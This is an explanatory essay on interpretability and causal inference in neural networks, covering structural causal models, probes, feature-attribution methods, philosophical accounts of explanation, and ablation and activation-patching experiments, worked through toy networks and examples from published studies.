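# Deep networks as sequences of learned steps: what causal claims the layered description supports

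## What does it mean to describe a trained network as a sequence of learned steps?

A deep neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of simpler functions. The input list may hold the brightness of each point in an image, or codes for the words of a question. The output list usually holds a score for each possible answer. With x for the input, y for the output and L for the number of functions in the series, the whole network is

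y = f_L( ... f_2(f_1(x)) ... ).

A trained network is a composition of functions in which f_1 acts on the input, f_2 acts on the output of f_1, and so on up to f_L. Each function is a layer, and the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next is a hidden state. "Hidden" means only that the list is neither the network's input nor its output, and anyone who runs the network can print it.

Before training starts, engineers fix the number of layers, the length of the hidden state, the general form of each layer's formula and which layer feeds which. Training then sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the formulas. It runs the network on many examples, measures the error of the output, and each time shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI on two language models, gives a sense of the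 proportions. The larger model has 61 layers and a hidden state of 7,168 numbers for each word position, and the smaller one has 43 layers and 4,096 numbers. All the design choices of this kind fit on a page or two. The larger model also has 1.6 trillion weights, which came out of training on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

People specify the sequence of steps in a deep network, but training determines what each step does. Training mostly measures error at the output, so it doesn't directly push the hidden states in the middle of the network to be meaningful to a human reader.

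### What a layer does

The plainest kind is the feedforward layer. It forms weighted sums of the incoming numbers, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed non-linear function to each result. A common choice for that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. In symbols,

h_(l+1) = ReLU(W_l h_l + b_l),

where h_l is the hidden state that enters layer l, W_l is the table of weights and b_l holds the constants. The non-linear function is there for a reason. A weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum, so without ReLU or something like it a hundred layers could do no more than one.

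In this form the new hidden state replaces the old one. Most very deep networks work differently and add to it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + update_l(h_l).

Networks built this way are called residual networks. *Loopback Transformer* (2026), which credits the idea to He and colleagues' 2016 work, shows that repeating the addition makes the last hidden state equal to the first plus the sum of all the updates. Each layer computes its update from the running total that reaches it, so changing an early update will generally change the later ones too, and the layers can't be treated as separate contributors to the sum. A residual network is still a chain in the sense of the first formula, with f_l(h) = h + update_l(h).

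Some recent designs no longer use the plain sum. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* carry a hidden state four times the usual width from layer to layer and mix its parts by a learned rule. In Attention Residuals, a design that *Loopback Transformer* reviews, a layer receives a weighted average of the starting state and all earlier updates, with weights that depend on their content. These networks also fit the first formula if "hidden state" covers everything the network has stored for later layers.

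The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a residual network with two updates in each layer. Its hidden state contains one list of numbers for every token position in the text. The first hidden state, h_0, comes from a learned table with an entry for each token in the vocabulary. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the layer in four lines, which in slightly plainer notation are:

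- a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_l))
- g_l = h_l + a_l
- m_l = Feedforward_l(Norm(g_l))
- h_(l+1) = g_l + m_l

Norm only rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others, then adds a mixture of what they hold. In "Anna gave Tom the pen because he", attention can bring information about Tom to the position of "he". The feedforward part then processes each position separately, using the same parameters for all of them.

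### From the last hidden state to a decision

In a language model, one more table of weights turns the last hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. As *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, the next token depends directly on the last hidden state at only one position, the final one in the prompt. Information from the rest of the text can therefore affect the next token only if attention has already carried it to that position. For a yes/no question, researchers commonly compare the scores of "Yes" and "No" and count the higher one as the decision. Chat systems often draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities instead, but this happens after the last layer has run.

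A network's scores can carry information that its decisions do not. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an extreme case, a model that picks the same class every time even though the score of another class reveals the right answer exactly. A more common worry in experiments is that a change inside the network may move the scores without changing the decision. A claim that some layer "affects the output" is therefore vague unless it specifies whether "output" means the scores or the decision.

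### A causal model of a very small network

The causal language used here comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from its direct causes. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and these determine the rest. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe solving a model without loops by starting with the variables that have no causes and then computing each other variable once its causes have values. They remark that for programs, this is just running the computation forward. A network's forward run proceeds the same way, and Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, prove that every feedforward network has a matching structural causal model.

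A network with two inputs is enough to show the parts. It compares two numbers, x1 and x2, and its hidden layer borrows from a larger hand-built example in the work of Geiger and colleagues:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2
- the decision is "different" if y exceeds 0.5, and "same" otherwise

h1 is the amount by which x1 exceeds x2 (or 0 if it does not), h2 is the amount by which x2 exceeds x1 (or 0 if it does not), and y is the distance between x1 and x2. On the input (1, 0), h1 is ReLU(1) = 1 and h2 is ReLU(−1) = 0, so y is 1 and the decision is "different".

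An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of the values of its causes, and lets everything downstream run as usual. Formally, it replaces the variable's function with a constant. For example, if we keep the input at (1, 0) and set h1 to 0, h2 is still 0, but y is now 0 + 0 = 0 and the decision becomes "same". The table shows the results of this intervention for all four inputs made of zeros and ones.

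| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y | Decision | y with h1 set to 0 | Decision with h1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | same | 0 | same |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | different | 0 | same |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | different | 1 | different |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | same | 0 | same |

Setting h1 to 0 changes one decision out of four. On (0, 1) it has no effect, because h1 was already 0 and the decision comes from h2. So even in a network this small, "the decision depends on h1" is true of some inputs and false of others. Whether it is true also depends on the value the experimenter picks. On (1, 1), setting h1 to 1 would turn "same" into "different", while setting it to 0 has no effect. Zero is a convenient choice, but researchers often use the value the variable takes on another input instead.

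Setting a variable also differs from observing it. Suppose the four inputs are equally likely. Without intervention, h1 is 0 for three of them, and the decision is "different" for one of those three. If we instead set h1 to 0 in every run, the decision is "different" for one input in four. The frequencies differ because the intervention includes the input (1, 0), for which h1 would otherwise be 1.

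A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular run, given what did happen, if some variable had been different. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) lists Pearl's three steps for working this out. Abduction works back from the outcome to the outside values that most likely produced it, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction runs the altered model forward. For example, if a record shows only that h1 was 1, and inputs are limited to zeros and ones, the input must have been (1, 0). Setting h1 to 0 and running the model forward shows that this run would have ended in "same".

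In most fields, abduction is the hard step in answering a counterfactual. A doctor who wonders whether a patient would have recovered without the drug does not know everything about the patient that affects recovery, and cannot treat the same patient twice. With a network, the input is usually recorded and the layers add no randomness. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes, for a three-layer example, that the input and the intervention together determine all the hidden states and the output. The counterfactual can therefore be answered by running the network once more with the intervention applied.

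### Computing, depending and understanding

Suppose someone says that layer 12 of a language model "works out whether the statement is true". They could mean that the layer computes something that indicates whether the statement is true, that the model's answer depends on this result, or that they understand how the layer computes it. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

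A layer can compute something that does not affect the network's output. If we add a third hidden number, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), to the small network and leave y as it was, then on inputs of zeros and ones, h3 equals 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. Anyone can read this from the layer without error, but changing h3 never changes a decision, because y does not use it.

Real networks have the same gap, but it is harder to see. The standard tool for finding out what a hidden state contains is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the hidden state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared availability and use in a 12-layer vision transformer they had trained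 to count shapes. Such a network cuts the image into patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens, with one extra position that collects the result. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape more than 90% of the time. Yet when they overwrote that patch's hidden state with the one from an image with a different count, the prediction did not change. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on these patches, but the same kind of overwriting changed the prediction from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 1.

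This is a toy task, and the overwriting test used 20 pairs of images. A linear probe that does poorly may also have missed information encoded in a form it cannot detect. But that problem doesn't apply to the final-layer result, and one clear case is enough to show that information can be present without being used.

The evidence is less clear in a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, splitting the hidden state at layer 20 into thousands of learned components. Of the 100 components that the probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's True/False output was most sensitive. Removing components from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped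 1%. Part of that difference is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the overlapping components partly for their effect on the output. When they chose components using one half of the data and tested on the other, the figures were closer, at about 12% and 8.5%. The small overlap seems more telling, because it means that most of the components that the probe weighted heavily mattered less to the answer.

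Understanding a learned step is different from knowing that a decision depends on it. Geiger and colleagues open with a thought experiment in which scientists can record and manipulate every part of a living brain without limit, and ask what would still be missing from an explanation of thought. They note that many writers have argued that a great deal would be. Researchers do have this access to artificial networks, limited almost only by computing power. They can print all the weights of a layer, set any hidden number to any value and establish beyond doubt that a decision depends on it, and still have no description of the layer shorter than the weights themselves. A learned function with no shorter description is an opaque step. The small network has no opaque steps, since "the amount by which x1 exceeds x2" fully describes h1, and h3 is just as easy to understand, although no decision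 depends on it.

The formula at the start of this section is true of a trained network by construction, so it doesn't need experimental confirmation. It is much less clear whether describing a network as a chain of learned steps supports causal claims about how an input leads to a decision, and if so, which ones.

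## Is a chain of layers a causal model?

A chain of layers is a causal model by Pearl's definition, and the proof takes only a few lines. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this result trivial just before they state it as their Proposition 1. It is harder to say what the result allows anyone to claim about a network's decision, because a corollary removes the hidden layers from the model.

### Two short proofs

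To build a structural causal model from a feedforward network, we treat each neuron, meaning a single number in a layer, as a variable. Each neuron in layer i is already a function of the neurons in layer i − 1, so the network's formulas serve as the causal functions. Nothing in the network computes the input neurons, so in the proof, each one is a function of an outside variable that stands for whatever produced the data. Every arrow between neurons runs from one layer to the next, so the model has no loops.

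The proof gives each input its own independent outside variable, which would make the inputs independent of one another. Real inputs are rarely independent, and elsewhere in the paper Chattopadhyay and colleagues let several inputs share an outside cause. The argument for the later layers holds whether or not the inputs are independent.

The proof does not assume that the network has been trained. A network with random weights therefore also has a matching causal model, and so does any other function written as a series of simpler ones. Proposition 1 justifies talking about interventions on a network, but it is not evidence that a given layer does anything worth naming.

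Corollary 1.1 removes the hidden layers. Starting from the output, we replace each hidden neuron with its formula in terms of the layer before, and repeat until only inputs remain. In the small network of the previous section, y = h1 + h2 becomes

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1),

which is the distance between x1 and x2. The reduced model contains x1, x2 and y, with arrows straight from the inputs to the output. For every intervention on the inputs, it gives the same y as the full model.

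So a causal claim from input to output needs no intermediate steps. "Changing x1 from 1 to 0 would have turned 'different' into 'same'" is true of the small network on the input (1, 0), and equally true of a hundred-layer network that computes the same function or a one-line program that subtracts two numbers and drops the sign. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count it as a merit of their method that its results do not depend on how a network implements its function. But this independence also means that experiments on inputs alone can't support the layered description over any other description of the same function. The chain matters only for claims that mention a hidden state, such as "with h1 set to 0, the decision on (1, 0) would have been 'same'". That claim can't be stated in the reduced model, which has no h1.

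### The average effect of an input

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the reduced model to measure how much an input feature matters. They define the average causal effect (ACE) of setting feature x_i to the value α as

ACE = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline.

Here do(x_i = α) is Pearl's notation for an intervention, and E is an average over the other inputs. For the baseline, they set x_i to values spread evenly over its range and average the results. The direct way to compute the first term is to hold x_i at α, run the network on the whole data set with everything else unchanged, and average the outputs. This is slow and noisy with many features, so they approximate the term from the means and covariances of the inputs and the curvature of the network's function.

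Averaging can cancel out an input's effects. Suppose that in the small network x2 is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If we set x1 to 0, y is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so its average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if we set x1 to 1 or to any value in between. The baseline is then 0.5, so the ACE of x1 is zero at every value of x1. Yet switching x1 between 0 and 1 changes the decision on each of the four inputs.

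Chattopadhyay and colleagues motivate the averaging with the function y = ab, which they use to compare their approach with Integrated Gradients. This widely used method moves in a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and adds up how steeply the output changes with each feature along the way. With (2, 2) as the reference, it attributes about 3.5 to a on the input (3, 5) and about 51 on (3, 100). They call this misleading because a has the same value and the same reference in both cases. Their own measure gives the same result for both inputs. If we take 2 as the reference value for a, which their definition permits, the effect of a = 3 is the average of b over the data.

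The complaint seems too strong. On (3, 5), resetting a to 2 lowers y from 15 to 10, while on (3, 100) it lowers y from 300 to 200. The effect of a really is 5 in the first run and 100 in the second. An average is appropriate for describing what a does in general, but explaining one decision requires the effect in that run.

The method also assumes that the input features do not cause one another, so setting one leaves the others unchanged. This is plausible for images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that someone could paint over one part of a picture without changing the neighbouring pixels, even if the same lighting had affected them all. The assumption fails when a network's outputs become its later inputs. For recurrent networks that predict a sequence this way, Chattopadhyay and colleagues make the change at one time step, run the network forward, and use the later inputs that result.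 The assumption also fails for a language model writing a long answer, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one.

### Effects in the network and effects in the world

One of their tests separates what the data contain from what a network uses. They trained a very small recurrent network to sort sequences of numbers into two classes. The first three numbers were near 1 in one class and near −1 in the other, and the rest were noise, so all three were equally informative about the class. The network reached 98.94% accuracy. Their method gave the third number an effect of zero, while Integrated Gradients gave it a positive attribution. To check, they replaced one number at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none.

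The third number predicts the class well, so someone who studied only the data would have expected this network to use it, but it does not. The low counts for the first two numbers can also mislead, since a prediction may stay the same when one number is changed only because another number carries the same information.

Causal direction can also differ between the network and the world. Suppose a network estimates the probability of flu from a patient's temperature and other measurements. Flu raises the patient's temperature, whereas in the network a higher temperature raises the flu score. Typing in a lower temperature would therefore lower the score, but cooling the patient would not cure the flu.

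*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this distinction in its notation, using one set of variables for the true features of an object and another for the numbers fed into the algorithm. Normally the two agree, but an intervention on the algorithm changes only the second set. To work out the effect on the output, we need to know only that the algorithm's inputs cause its output. We don't need to know how the real features affect one another, so we can't learn anything about those relations from the result.

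### Setting one feature when features are correlated

This distinction settles a dispute about what it means to "know" only some of a network's inputs. Many explanation methods need the network's expected output when some features are fixed and the rest are not. Averaging over the cases in the data that share the fixed values gives a conditional expectation. Fixing the values by intervention and drawing the remaining features from their usual distribution gives an interventional expectation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two are equal only when the features are independent.

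Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a function that ignores one of its inputs, f(x1, x2) = x1. In their data x1 and x2 are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

| Features fixed | Conditional expectation | Interventional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

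These methods turn such numbers into Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors using a rule from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. With conditional expectations, x2 contributes 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. x1 also gets 0.25, so a feature the function doesn't use receives as much credit as the one that determines the output. With interventional expectations, x2 gets 0 and x1 gets the whole 0.5.

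The popular software package SHAP came with a theory based on conditional expectations, but it computed interventional ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional expectations were the right quantity all along, and that bringing the software closer to its theory would make it worse. They also compared the two versions on linear models, taking a feature's correct contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Over 1,000 runs with simulated data and 1,000 with smartphone motion data, they found the interventional version more accurate. This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, and the example with the unread feature is a better argument. For a linear model, the interventional version computes exactly the formula they used as the correct answer, so the test was almost certain to favour it.

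To compute an interventional expectation for x2 in the example, we must evaluate f on (0, 1), a combination that never occurs in the data. This is harmless here because we know the formula. But a trained network may behave strangely on a record that combines an age of six with thirty years of work experience, since nothing in training shaped its output there. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious problem for the interventional choice. It finds the conditional choice no easier, because that requires a further model of how the features depend on each other. It also reports that some researchers want features the network never reads to receive credit. For example, if a lender's network reads an applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity, and postcode tracks ethnicity, an auditor may well want ethnicity to show up in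 the results.

The auditor's question is reasonable, but it is about the network and the population together. A further variant, in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), adds causal knowledge about the features, so that a feature can also receive credit for changing other features. If a higher income would lead an applicant to save more, income receives credit for the effect of those savings on the score. This may be the most useful answer for an applicant deciding what to do, but the claim about income and savings cannot be derived from the network's weights. The interventional version is the one to use for the narrower question of how an input leads this network to its output.

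### Are the operations of a layer causes?

So far "cause" has meant whatever Pearl's formalism makes of it. Philosophers disagree about whether a network's layers are causes in any fuller sense.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that a chain of layers is a causal model. Their example is an 18-layer network that assesses breast density from mammograms and had already been used in a clinic. They apply the philosopher Wesley Salmon's theory that an explanation shows how an event fits into the causal structure of the world. In this theory, a causal process, such as a sound wave, carries a mark or a structure continuously through space and time. A causal interaction happens when such processes meet and change each other. Erasmus and colleagues class the input of the image and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between nodes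 and layers as causal interactions.

This is part of a broader argument that familiar theories of explanation already cover neural networks. One older theory requires only that we deduce the event from laws and particular facts. For the mammogram network, Erasmus and colleagues would list all the weights, the architecture and the input values, and derive the classification from them. They insist that such a derivation is an explanation however complex it is, although the complexity may stop anyone from understanding it. By that standard, we could explain a reply from the larger DeepSeek-V4 model by deriving it from the model's 1.6 trillion weights and the prompt. The position is consistent, but calling a network "explainable" in this sense doesn't imply that anyone can understand the explanation.

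In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman objects to the causal part, arguing that a machine learning model is an abstract object, so strictly speaking nothing inside it causes anything. One reason is that textbooks define a model as a function that a procedure fits to data, and explanations are meant to tell us about that function. The other is that a model is also software, and Buijsman sides with philosophers who take software to be a specification that many machines can carry out. The specification is distinct from any of those machines, and it sets a standard by which a given run can be faulty. Buijsman accepts that a physical run on a chip involves many causes, but denies that we want to know about them when we ask for an explanation of the model.

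He has a point about Salmon's theory in particular. A convolution, considered as arithmetic, has no location and carries no mark through space. The electrical charges that realise it have locations and carry marks, but their layout does not resemble the usual drawing of a network, since a chip can reuse the same circuits for successive layers. Erasmus and colleagues themselves suggest treating the hardware as elementary and explaining the network at the level of nodes and layers. That is sensible, but it moves the explanation away from the physical processes that made Salmon's theory apply.

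### Interventions without causes

Buijsman keeps the experiments but replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, which he expresses in statements about what the model would have returned for a different input. Counterfactual statements are awkward in pure mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. He borrows a proposal by Baron and colleagues (2020), who evaluate such statements by considering impossible situations that are otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. Statements about a different input to a fixed model are simpler to evaluate, because we can run the model on that input and see what it returns.

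Hidden states are a harder case. On the input (1, 0), h1 must be 1 by arithmetic, so "if h1 had been 0" supposes something impossible. The statement can be read without this problem as a comparison of two functions, the original and one in which the constant 0 replaces the formula for h1. Pearl defines an intervention as this kind of replacement.

Buijsman then asks whether changes to a model qualify as interventions under the four conditions the philosopher James Woodward set in 2003. They are meant to pick out manipulations that reveal only the effect of one variable, X, on another, Y. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from the conditions and checks whether changes to inputs, training data and internal parts meet what remains. The table applies the conditions to setting h1 to 0 in the small network, with h1 as X and y as Y.

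| Woodward's condition | Setting h1 to 0 |
|---|---|
| The intervention causes X | The experimenter's command fixes the value of h1 |
| It cuts X off from its other causes | h1 no longer depends on x1 or x2 |
| It affects Y only through X | The command leaves h2 and the formula for y untouched |
| It is statistically independent of causes of Y that bypass X | The experimenter does not decide when to set h1 by looking at h2 |

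The conditions rule out making h1 equal 0 by setting x1 to 0, because x1 also affects y through h2. On (1, 1), h1 is already 0, yet setting x1 to 0 makes h2 equal 1 and changes the answer from "same" to "different". The fourth condition is easy to break in a study of people, for example when doctors give a drug to the patients who seem to need it. With a network, we can instead run the same input with and without the change and compare the outputs.

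Buijsman concludes that model changes meet all four conditions apart from the presence of causation itself. The remaining difficulty is the direction of explanation. We explain outputs by inputs, but equations can be read both ways, so y = h1 + h2 can also be written as h1 = y − h2. Some software even starts from a desired output and finds the smallest change in the input that would produce it, so the counterfactuals seem to run backwards too.

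Buijsman answers that a program has an order of execution. Any machine that runs the model must compute h1 before y, and overwriting y afterwards doesn't alter h1. This seems right, but it brings back part of what he set out to exclude. If explanations are about the function a model computes, Corollary 1.1 applies, the hidden steps disappear, and no order of execution is left. The order belongs to the procedure, and Buijsman allows that its direction may come from causation in the machines that run it.

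Some explanations of a model's behaviour have no such direction, and he does not try to fit them into the scheme. His example is a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), which shows that three common statistical standards of fairness cannot all hold at once except in special cases. The theorem explains why a model that fully meets one standard falls short on another. No layer causes this shortfall, and intervening on a hidden state could not prevent it.

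### Computation as causal structure

Geiger and colleagues assume the opposite, that a computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. By this they mean that it identifies what makes a difference to an outcome, answers questions about what would happen if things were different, and gives some control over the result. They point out that programmers already think this way when they look for the variable that caused a bug. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can also be described causally if we treat the cells of its tape as variables and let an experimenter hold a cell at a fixed symbol. In their view, anyone who explains a system by its computation has assumed a causal reading of this kind, even if they don't say so.

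They separate computations from functions more sharply than Buijsman does. For them, a computational model in the relevant sense needs parts that can be changed separately, so a purely mathematical definition of which outputs go with which inputs does not qualify. The small network and the one-line subtraction program then count as two computations of one function, and only the network has an h1 to set.

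The two positions are closer than their labels suggest. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to define implementing a computation as a relation between two abstract objects, both of them causal models. On this account, we must describe a brain or a chip by a causal model before we can claim that it carries out a computation. Buijsman could accept nearly all of this and object only to the word "causal". But not all philosophers of computation share the assumption that the models describing computations are causal. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that Gualtiero Piccinini (2015) explicitly denies that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Their framework is built on the assumption, so it shows how useful the assumption can be but does not prove it to someone who rejects it.

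Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internals of neural networks, mostly treat the chain of layers as a causal model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the field as an attempt to understand neural networks through causal explanations.

### Layers and the parts of a mechanism

The word "mechanistic" has its own philosophical tradition. In the life sciences, explaining something often means finding its mechanism, the organised parts whose activities together produce it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks this way, because methods that explain one decision at a time do not reveal how the whole system works.

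Kästner and Crook describe three activities that biologists combine. Decomposition breaks what the system does into simpler sub-functions. Localisation assigns a sub-function to the part that supposedly carries it out. Recomposition builds the system back up from what researchers have learned. Researchers repeat these activities, correcting earlier guesses as they go.

They illustrate the benefit with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP could classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights influential pixels would correctly point to the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label outweighs the fruit. Goh and colleagues (2021) found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this makes the error easy to explain and lets one predict similar errors with other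 labels.

Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the same strategy to 2021 work by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI on how the image network InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers sorted the neurons of its first five convolutional layers into families according to what each responds to, and traced the connections that lead to the curve detectors. In the resulting account, early filters for simple patterns feed detectors for rough lines, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors themselves. The researchers also set out to write the inferred algorithm into a new network by hand, a step called recomposition.

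The account follows the order of the layers, but its parts, as is typical, are groups of neurons within layers and the connections between them. Kästner and Crook say they are interested in the structure that emerges in training rather than the architecture that programmers specified, and they expect many of the relevant parts to be spread over neurons in ways that the architecture doesn't mark. Engineers choose the layers before training begins, so there is no general reason why a layer should coincide with a part that has a single function. The chain of layers gives researchers an initial decomposition into steps without further analysis, but they still have to find out which functions those steps perform and where.

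The dispute about abstract objects also affects mechanistic explanation. Rabiza assumes that artificial neurons are mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the physical hardware. Since one circuit may serve many neurons in turn, this works best if "component" means a number stored at a certain stage of the run, not a fixed piece of the chip. On this reading, the causal model of a network is a fair description of its physical run. If someone overwrites the stored value of h1 before the machine uses it, the machine will produce a different y.

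### Claims that hold on either view

Engineers can use most practical claims about a network without deciding whether numbers have causal powers. "With x1 at 0, this network would have answered 'same'" is a causal claim for Erasmus and colleagues and a statement of counterfactual dependence for Buijsman, but both would check it by running the network again. The same goes for "with h1 set to 0, the answer on (1, 0) would have been 'same'", and for claims about training, such as the claim that a face recognition system would have made fewer errors on darker-skinned faces if its data had contained more of them.

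Neither view supports claims about the world outside the network. A network's output may depend on a patient's recorded temperature in a regular way, but whether we call that dependence causal or mathematical, it doesn't show what a fever does to the patient.

The views do differ when a machine fails to carry out its model. Buijsman says that the abstract model and a physical run give the same answers as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. If a damaged memory cell changes h1 from 1 to 0, the machine will output "same" on (1, 0) because of a physical fault that does not appear in the network's formulas. Rounding can cause a smaller difference. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two working machines that add the same terms in a different order may get slightly different sums. This can change the decision when the scores for "Yes" and "No" are almost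 equal.

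## What does changing an intermediate result show about a decision?

If we change an intermediate result, let the rest of the network run, and see a different output, then the output on that input depends on that result. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because later layers may have made up for the change. A changed output can also mislead if the change puts the network into a state that no input would produce.

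### Ablations and interchange interventions

An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. The component may be one number in a hidden state, a layer's whole update, or an attention head. An attention head is one of several units that run in parallel in an attention step and add their results to the hidden state. The experimenter replaces the component's result and compares the network's output with its output on a normal run. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the component's average over many inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another, randomly chosen input (resample ablation).

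An interchange intervention uses a value from a particular second input:

1. Run the network on a base input and record the output.
2. Run it on a source input and record the hidden states.
3. Run it on the base input again up to the chosen layer, and overwrite part of the hidden state with the same part from the source run.
4. Let the remaining layers run and compare the output with the first two.

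In the small network that compares two numbers, the base input (1, 0) and the source input (0, 1) both give "different". Copying only h1 from the source into the base run sets h1 to 0 and changes the decision to "same", which neither input produces on its own.

*PatchLens* (2026) describes the same procedure for a language model. The model completes the base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome" and the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris". The experimenter copies the hidden state at one layer and one token position from the source run into the base run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied state was enough to produce that answer in the new context. *PatchLens* concludes from an unchanged output that the relevant information was elsewhere, but this is too strong, because a second copy of the information about the Colosseum could keep the output at "Rome" even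 if the experimenter has overwritten the first.

### Copying a whole hidden state

In a strict chain, the output depends on the input only through the hidden state h at each layer, so y = g(h), where g is all the later layers. Replacing all of h with the hidden state from another input, the source, gives g(h_source), which is the source's output by definition. This works at every layer and for every pair of inputs, even in a network with random weights. The success of a whole-state intervention is therefore not evidence about what any layer does, and only partial interventions are informative.

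Copying states at some positions from a transformer's run on one prompt into its run on another is a partial intervention, but the result can still be known in advance if the copying is done before the first layer or after the last. The informative results come from the layers in between. After the last layer, the next token depends only on the state at the final position, so copying that state always transfers the first prompt's answer. Before the first layer, copying the states at all the positions where the prompts differ is the same as changing the prompt.

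In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted some of the numbers in a sequence and then copied states from the clean run into the corrupted one. In the first layer of a 10-layer model, copying at a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of copying at an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, copying at uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position. The effect was almost guaranteed to start at the corrupted positions and end at the final one, so the finding is the depth at which it moves. In the language models they tested, that depth varied with the task.

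### Total, direct and indirect effects

Changing one component may also change later components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates the consequences using standard definitions from causal inference. Z is the component being changed, z is its original value, z′ is the replacement, M stands for the other components, and Y is the output of the unchanged run.

- Total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y
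- Direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M held at its original values) − Y
- Indirect effect = Y(Z = z, M set to its values from the ablated run) − Y

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The three quantities can differ a great deal even in a network of two hidden numbers:

- a = x
- b = ReLU(x − a)
- y = a + b

With x = 1, a is 1, b is 0 and y is 1. The table shows what happens when we set a to 0.

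| Run | a | b | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Total effect: set a to 0 and let b react | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct effect: set a to 0 and hold b at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indirect effect: keep a at 1 and set b to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

In the unchanged run, a supplies the whole output, but someone who only ablated it would see no change and might conclude that it does nothing. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because y is a plain sum, but they do not always do so.

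Direct effects are easy to estimate in a residual network. Because the last hidden state is a sum of updates, the experimenter can apply the final table of weights to a single update and see how much it adds to each score. This requires holding the final normalisation fixed, as McGrath and colleagues do. The estimate misses any component that affects the scores only by supplying information to later components. This includes every component at an earlier token position, which can affect the next token only through attention.

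### Backup causes

Philosophers call this problem preemption. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), a computer science paper, gives the example of a private who charges on a general's order, with a major's order as a backup. If the general had given no order, the private would have charged anyway, so the charge doesn't depend on the general's order in the simple counterfactual sense. Most people would still say that the general's order caused it. In the worked example, a corresponds to the general's order and b to the major's.

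Overdetermination is a related case in which two causes operate at the same time and each would be enough on its own. If two attention heads each raise the score of "Yes" far enough to win, removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so testing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that overdetermination makes counterfactual experiments systematically miss true causes. Collecting more data would not help, because the test would miss the same redundant components each time.

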